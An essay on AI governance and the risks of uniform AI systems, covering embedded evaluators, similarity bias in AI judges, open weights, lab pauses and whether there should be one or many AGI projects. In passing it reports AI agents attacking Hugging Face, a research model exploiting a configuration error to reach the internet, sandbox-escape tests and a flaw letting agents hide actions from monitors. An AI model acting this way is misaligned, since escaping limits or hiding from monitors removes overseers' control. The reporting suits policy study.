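Secrecy can reduce how much the lessons from one laboratory carry over to another, even when their systems are similar. METR now has a team inside Anthropic, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. Anthropic also normally withholds its models' architecture from the evaluators, because they may work for other companies too. The team can publish its conclusions, so some lessons will still reach other laboratories,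 but probably not the technical details that would be most useful there.

The example also assumes that the total amount of testing is fixed. Ten developers could each pay for 100 weeks, but they would be competing for a small number of experienced people. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, which tests AI models for safety risks, will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. That is about 100 person-weeks, the whole budget in the example, spent on one question at one company.

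### Models checking models

Testers can check more in the time they have by giving some of the work to AI models. The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' analysis often left out important details or was wrong and overconfident.

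Better models may fix some of this, but an AI checker has a further weakness if it shares the blind spots of the system it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this weakness. They score the similarity of two models on multiple-choice questions with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

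Observed agreement is how often the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it gives the options. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if they kept their accuracy but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options should agree on about 65% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. Comparing probabilities instead of final answers avoids counting it as a complete disagreement when one model gives an answer a 51% probability and the other gives it 49%.

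Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge whether 39 models had answered 8,707 difficult questions correctly. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on their own knowledge. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, partly because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

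One judge, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked a small version of the same model right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B right 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, graded against an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

A judge can produce this result without any loyalty. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will mark "Sydney" as correct, and the models most like it will benefit most often. Choosing a judge from another company helps only if that company's model makes different mistakes.

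Differences also help when one model teaches another. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 points. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had less in common, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy. The smaller model could sometimes supply knowledge that the larger one lacked.

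More capable models seem to share more mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

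Jo and colleagues' objection to earlier studies also applies here, because κ treats all wrong answers as equally tempting. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. But a question can be easy for most models and still have one very tempting wrong answer. The experiments are also correlational, and nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without changing how capable it is.

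Standardising on one design would therefore let human testers concentrate their effort but leave them without an unrelated model to help. The loss of that help matters more as people hand over more of the checking to AI. When people can easily see a model's misbehaviour themselves, it matters little that its copies would miss it, but a second design may be worth the extra weeks of testing if only another AI could notice the problem.

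### Reaching the developers

Most ways to control AI developers depend on where the developers do business, what they have agreed to and what they need to buy, rather than on what kind of system they build.

| Lever | Whom it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe | May miss models used only inside a company |
| Illinois's audit law | Developers that the state has authority over | Little hold on developers elsewhere |
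| Embedded evaluators | Companies that let them in | The company sets the terms |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary |
| Chip supply | Nearly every large developer | Limits the amount of computation, not how carefully developers use it |

The EU has the strongest legal powers in the table. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it and order its developer to take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a law focused on what companies sell could easily have failed to cover it.

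Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about inspections. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. That is too late to catch harm the model does during the company's internal use, and testers learn little about the company's own monitoring. A model may also detect it is being tested and behave better than usual.

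Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to much the same tools that its own risk assessors use. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can publicly object to these removals. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

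OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is checking OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

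Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all and thinks it chose good organisations, but agrees that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

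These differences make companies harder to compare. If METR reports more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI, Anthropic may have more problems, or METR may have been able to look in more places. A shared minimum standard of access would make the comparison easier, even if the companies' models had nothing in common.

OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, in which six companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba aren't among the six. A signatory could also keep its promise while telling outsiders very little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries about this even for laws that require companies to publish risk assessments. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework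 for a California law and keeps another as its real policy.

Courts can act without a company's agreement, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Controls on chips can affect companies that have signed no agreements and don't sell in Europe, because nearly all large developers depend on the same few suppliers. This shared dependence makes a varied field easier to control. But cutting off a developer's chip supply also slows its safety research, and the developer can keep using the chips it already has. Chip controls also do little to stop people from running a model that someone else has trained.

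### What open weights put out of reach

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can record how people use it, block accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Once people download the weights, the company has none of these controls over their copies. Users can also fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals. A regulator can fine the publisher and have the official download page taken down, but it can't recall copies people have already saved, especially in other countries.

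It is hard to get a safety correction to every user, even when users are willing to install it. If 1,000 companies run their own copies of a model and 95% of them install the correction within a month, 50 companies will still be running the faulty version. That may be good enough if the fault gives customers wrong answers, but not if one faulty copy can cause a disaster.

The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rules that apply only to closed models are therefore effective for about four months before people can get similar abilities from open-weight models. A government that wants more time has to act before the weights are published, for example by requiring tests first, and it needs other governments to do the same.

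Open weights do make models easier to understand, because outside researchers can study them without a company's permission. Parikh's tests of successive training stages, for example, relied on published copies. Publishing a model can help people find its faults, but it can also make those faults much harder to fix in every copy.

### Pausing alone

OpenAI tried slowing down on its own in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October.

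According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used its pause in training to have teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research published a review from earlier in the year that had found more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

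When OpenAI paused in September, its rivals carried on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The pause can't have crippled OpenAI, because it later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second on Artificial Analysis' combined index.

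Anthropic then slowed down too, announcing on 30 November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments are continuing, which will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

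A six-week pause is long at the frontier, where the typical record-holder has kept its record for about seven weeks. At recent rates of progress, six weeks adds roughly two to three points on the Epoch index. A leader that waits can therefore lose much of its lead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the winner less careful. The pause may make the company's own systems safer, but it does not stop a rival from building a dangerous system in the meantime.

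Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a joint approach in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, because a company won't want to wait unless it can be confident that its rivals are waiting too. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* also asks for coordination.

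Competition law is one obstacle. If rival companies agree to delay their products, the agreement can look like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on the problem, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

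A law would avoid that problem by imposing the same delay on every company it covers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help build later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each model could help build the next one instantly, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

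Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan would make the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who control it. Le Pogam also expects the big companies to write the rules to suit themselves. The risk of a captured or incompetent regulator is real, but a rule that only sets a minimum does less damage when it fails, because companies, states and courts can still demand more. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

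An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei argues that the United States can tolerate some delay if it keeps its controls on chip exports. He also supports a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has taken steps to set up. A hotline could spread a warning quickly, but it wouldn't let either country check whether the other had slowed down.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI thinks the most promising way to set these thresholds is to combine other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain about the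 next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Similarity between systems matters more for this proposal than for a law on audits or waiting periods. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's condition that standards must "accommodate different technical approaches", but perplexity is a useful common scale only while every developer builds much the same kind of model. A system that didn't predict text would have no perplexity to report. Even among today's models, perplexity can miss important progress. DeepSeek's R1 was far more capable than V3, but a threshold based on how well their shared base model predicted text would have rated them the same.

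## Should there be one AI project, a few or many?

A laboratory that pauses alone can lose its lead to a rival that continues. Merging the rivals into a single project would remove that problem, but nobody could then compete with the project or check its claims. Governments could instead keep a few companies at the frontier, or let capable open-weight models spread to anyone who wants them.

| Shape | Who holds power | What a single failure could do | What an overseer could see |
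|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | Its leaders and the government behind them | A flaw, theft or coup inside the project could affect everything it runs | Nearly everything, if the leaders allow it, but there is no rival to compare it with |
| A few similar rivals | A handful of companies, and any government that can direct them | A flaw in a shared method could affect them all, and one careless company could still cause a disaster alone | Few companies to visit, and lessons from one mostly apply to the others |
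| A few different rivals | The same handful | A design flaw usually stops at one company, but one careless company could still cause a disaster | Few companies to visit, but each needs its own experts |
| Many open systems | Many users, though whoever publishes the popular models and owns the computers keeps a good deal | Any user could misuse a copy, and a flaw in a popular base model could reach thousands of products | The models themselves, but not what people do with private copies |

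Today's field is a mixture, with a few fairly similar companies in front and open-weight models about four months behind. The number of owners doesn't determine how varied the systems are. A thousand owners may all run the same base model. A single project can also contain variety, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a central project give each approach to AI safety its own team, because nobody knows which approach will work.

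### Merging the western projects

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how combining all AGI development by the United States and its allies into one project would affect racing, security and power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to skip precautions. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and governments could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

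Merging US AI projects could either ease or worsen the race with China. Suppose the United States would reach AGI six months before China, and merging its projects would save four months. Its lead would grow to ten months, and it could use some of that time for testing. But if China also merged its projects and saved four months, the lead would still be six months, and both countries would have less time to prepare. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic, or pausing it might be politically hard if it was created to beat China.

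It is also uncertain whether merging AI projects would improve security. Suppose spies have an independent 10% chance of stealing the best model from each of three companies. The chance that they get at least one is 27%. A single project with government protection might cut this to 5%, but it would also be a far more tempting target. Merging would still help unless the extra attacks pushed the chance of theft back above 27%. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the means and a strong motive to keep trying.

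Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. A project without competitors has little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have only weaker AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover if someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to a particular person. The project would also work more closely with the government, which would remove another independent centre of power. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but the project might ignore them if it became powerful enough.

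Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging AI projects into one would be "probably net bad". It thinks getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Whether AI projects should merge depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, which Forethought puts at less than 10%. Suppose merging would reduce that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misalignment is 10%, merging removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so it isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 40%, merging removes 8 points and adds 3, so it clearly is. People who agree on these effects can therefore still disagree about merging because they estimate the risk from misalignment differently.

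Forethought also rejects the argument that a merger is bound to happen. Training costs may rise, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can both break even. A government could stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell its rivals the weights of an earlier model, trained with a tenth of the effective computation. Alternatively, a central project could train the base models and let competing companies fine-tune them.

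Both measures divide power by making the systems more alike, so they also make it more likely that the companies' products share a flaw.

### The best case for one project

The case for a single project is strongest if several democracies control it. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours such a project. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, being able to pause for even a few months could be extremely valuable, and a project with no close rivals could do so without being overtaken. It could also develop helpful uses of AI before dangerous ones, and its models would be easier to protect.

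The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States and eight other countries would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide everyday matters. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

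Physical safeguards would back up the voting rules. Only half of the data centres would be in the United States, and all the founders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

These safeguards would make it harder for one country to seize the project, but they could cause other failures. If each of the nine founders could use the kill switches alone, and each had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be 37%. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent most of these mistakes but slow the response to a real emergency.

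The plan also involves training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project well ahead, and these would bring AGI closer. The members would gain time for safety only if they used their lead to slow down, and they may find it hard to get a majority to vote for caution when the project is close to a great economic or military prize.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares an AI project run by the United States and its allies with private projects and purely national ones. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. A national project ranks first on security, and private companies rank first only on feasibility, since they already exist. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are.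 The allied project ranks last on feasibility, which could outweigh all its advantages.

Belfield's argument assumes that training frontier models will keep getting more expensive, until only giant companies and governments can afford it. If cheaper methods let smaller developers catch up, a central project would lose its monopoly unless governments could stop those developers from training such models.

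A central project would need strong internal oversight, since it would have no competitors to expose its mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training, and a team that measures risks but isn't responsible for managing them. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and would have an urgent channel for sending warnings to senior decision-makers. American intelligence agencies built a similar channel in 1959, and within a year it had cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster warnings wouldn't help, however, if the decision-makers had already decided not to stop.

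### A government with eight suppliers

The case against merging AI projects assumes that rival companies will limit each other's power. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows that rival companies may do little to limit their customers' power.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared the company a national security risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon had no replacement ready. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said moving to other models could take more than a month. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) quotes the defence undersecretary Emil Michael as saying he couldn't simply turn on a few other models, because connecting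 one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

The Pentagon then made agreements with eight leading developers, which promised to allow "all lawful use cases". In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to quickly bring in models from several companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Having more suppliers made the Pentagon less vulnerable to a breakdown or dispute. It also made a supplier's refusal less effective, because the government now needs only one of the eight to agree.

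The order weakens the suppliers' position in other ways too. It bars companies from disabling or changing a deployed system without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. It also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The government will therefore have several suppliers, all working on its terms.

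Lawfare finds it worrying that Anthropic's resolve, and not the law, stopped the Pentagon's plans. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that a supplier may not know how a government uses its model, because contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data. In the worst case described in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), a few enormous AI companies become part of the security state. There could then be only one real centre of power even if there were several projects.

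### The case for many

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of central control. A single organisation could impose its values on everyone, or attract ruthless people who want to run it. Other powers might attack it before it became too strong. It would also test its own systems less than many independent groups would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily.

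The essay treats these dangers as reasons for a multipolar future, but some of them have more to do with the systems than with who owns them.

| Argument for having many | Does it need many owners? | Does it need varied systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can impose their values on everyone | Yes | No |
| More people look for faults | Yes, and they need access | No, though AI testers are more useful if they have different blind spots |
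| One design flaw can't disable everything | No | Yes |
| One break-in can't compromise everything | No, if one owner separates its systems | Only if the same attack works on all of them |
| People can learn from early mistakes | No, if one owner stays willing and able to correct them | No, but different designs provide more to learn from |

A single owner can do some of this. The essay's example is seL4, a small piece of core software that keeps the parts of a computer system separate. Each part gets only the access it needs, so an intruder who takes over one part can't automatically control the rest. A central AI project could use the same principle, although its leaders could still misuse the whole system.

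Supporters of plural futures also point out that societies with many centres of power have usually treated people better than dictatorships have. This history is good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might let a small group kill millions of people, since few past societies had to survive anything like that. The essay accepts that having many owners could spread the ability to carry out such attacks.

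Competition could also make AI systems worse over time. If one company's AI puts some of its effort into protecting bystanders and a rival's doesn't, the rival's may be cheaper and win more customers. Careful developers would then have to cut back on that protection or leave the market. A rule that applied to every company could prevent this, but different designs wouldn't, because the pressure comes from the number of competitors and what their customers reward.

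### Do different systems search better?

Some arguments for having many AIs concern scientific progress rather than power. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from a varied team of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. They draw on Lu Hong and Scott Page's mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, a varied group can solve hard problems better than a group of the best individuals.

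A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose agents are looking for the best of eight designs:

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 35 |

Ada checks the next two designs and moves only if one is better. Starting from design 1, she moves to design 2 and gets stuck because designs 3 and 4 are worse. Ben checks only the design three places ahead, and he gets stuck at design 1 because design 4 is worse. When they work together, Ada moves to design 2, Ben then finds design 5, and from there Ada finds design 7, the best of all. Ten copies of Ada would still stop at design 2 because they would all check the same designs.

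In a varied group, some people can also keep working on an unpopular idea. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept investigating, and in the 1980s they found that bacteria were the cause.

Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make AI agents differ. A developer can make their answers more random, tell them to take different points of view, or build them with different data and architectures. They expect the last method to produce the deepest differences, because a model that criticises its own work probably still has the gaps in knowledge it had when it did the work. This fits the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of near-identical agents failed to correct a shared mistake.

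Their argument rests on formal models and the history of science, not on trials of AI teams. In the example, Ada and Ben always know each design's true score, but in medicine it may take years to learn whether an idea works. A team gains much less from its best idea if it can't tell which one it is. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI teams to avoid most of the friction of human teamwork, but OpenAI's agents often got in each other's way.

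The argument for varied research teams is compatible with a single project, because a monopolist could train five very different models and have them work together.

### Choosing similarity layer by layer

Governments and companies could combine uniformity with variety by using common rules and reports for systems that have different base models.

| Layer | Alike or different? | Main reason | Main cost |
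|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and activity records | Alike | Inspectors can compare companies and pass on warnings | Companies have to change their systems and reveal more |
| Minimum safety standards | Alike | No company gains by going below them | A bad rule affects everyone |
| Safety tests | A common set, plus others that vary | Results are comparable, but one test's blind spot doesn't decide everything | More than one team of evaluators |
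| Base models for essential services | Different | A flaw in one is less likely to stop them all | Another developer's training costs |
| Cloud services | Different | One outage doesn't stop both the main system and its backup | Lost discounts and extra engineering |

Shared tests need the most care, because developers who all prepare for the same test may leave the same flaws in place. Suppose the shared test misses 20% of serious flaws, and so does a test by another evaluator. If they miss flaws independently, only 4% will get past both. If half of the flaws each test misses are ones that neither can detect, and the rest are missed independently, about 11% will get past both. The second test is still worth having, but adding one from an evaluator who uses the same methods would help much less.

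Standards can also reduce variety by accident. A rule requiring every model to keep a readable record of its reasoning would be easy for most current systems to follow, but it could exclude a safer design that doesn't reason in words. Regulators could avoid this by specifying what they need to know and letting developers propose ways to show it.

Another option is to divide AI by what it can do. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for a joint project that would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, particularly AI research and development. Other developers could still build systems for tasks such as forecasting. This would limit variety mainly where one bad system is enough to cause a disaster. The proposal depends on separating the dangerous abilities from the rest, and Forethought isn't sure that's possible. A model that is good at programming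 in general may also be good at programming AI.

### A hospital network chooses a backup

To see what these choices could cost, suppose a hospital network uses AI to decide which scans doctors should read first, and every hour without it costs $50,000 in overtime and delayed treatment. In an average year, the cloud service fails for 10 hours and the company that sells the product has another 20 hours of outages. There is also a 2% chance each year that someone finds a serious flaw in the base model and it is withdrawn. Without a backup, the hospitals would then need 30 days to install a replacement, and the downtime would cost $36 million.

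| Backup | Yearly cost of backup | Expected yearly cost of stoppages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Same product on another cloud | $0.3 million | $1.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Another company's product with the same base model, on another cloud | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | $1.3 million |
| A product with a different base model, on another cloud | $1.0 million | Almost nothing | $1.0 million |

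The backup with a different base model is the best choice here only because the network puts the chance of a withdrawal above about 1.1% a year. Below that, it isn't worth the extra $0.4 million it costs over a backup with the same base. A manager who has never seen a model withdrawn might well guess 0.5% and choose the cheaper product.

The figures also hold only if the backup works when the hospitals need it. The network would have to connect it to patient records, test it and train staff to use it before anything went wrong. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this takes more work than signing another contract. A second system also gives thieves another place to steal patient data.

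To catch the main model's mistakes that nobody notices, the network would have to run both models on the same scans instead of leaving the backup idle. Suppose the main model misses 1,000 urgent scans a year. A second model built on the same base might catch 200 of them, and one built on a different base might catch 600. But if the second model also raised 20,000 false alarms, checking them at five minutes each would take doctors almost 1,700 hours. The network might prefer to run both models only on the scans where a mistake would do the most harm.

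A power company faces similar choices, but it may be able to return to older software or human operators when its AI fails. That could be safer than switching to another AI, because the fallback doesn't share a base model or cloud service with the main system. The company would have to pay operators to keep practising, even in years when it didn't need them.

### Who would pay for variety?

Hospitals have a reason to buy their own backups, but much less reason to protect each other. Suppose 100 hospital networks use the most popular model and all choose the runner-up as their backup. If the runner-up has spare capacity for only ten of them, 90 will have no AI when the popular model fails. One network could pay more to use a third model as its backup, but most of the benefit would go to whichever network got the place it gave up.

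Customers are also unlikely to keep an extra developer in business just in case they need it. If training a competitive base model costs $5 billion a year, 5,000 hospital networks would each have to pay $1 million a year to cover it, even if answering their requests were free. Most customers would rather let somebody else pay.

A regulator could require hospitals and power companies to have a tested fallback and reserve enough capacity to use it. This would spread the cost across everyone who depends on these services. Competition remedies, which Korinek and Vipra recommend, could help more developers survive but wouldn't ensure that their models differed. A large government buyer could pay for variety directly, as long as it checked what its suppliers had in common.

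Countries may fund another developer to avoid depending on foreign AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could build frontier models and protect its members' sovereignty. The partnership might also give hospitals elsewhere a useful backup, depending on how it builds its models. If it saved money by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model or training on a rival model's answers, its members could control their own AI and still find that it had the same flaws as everyone else's.
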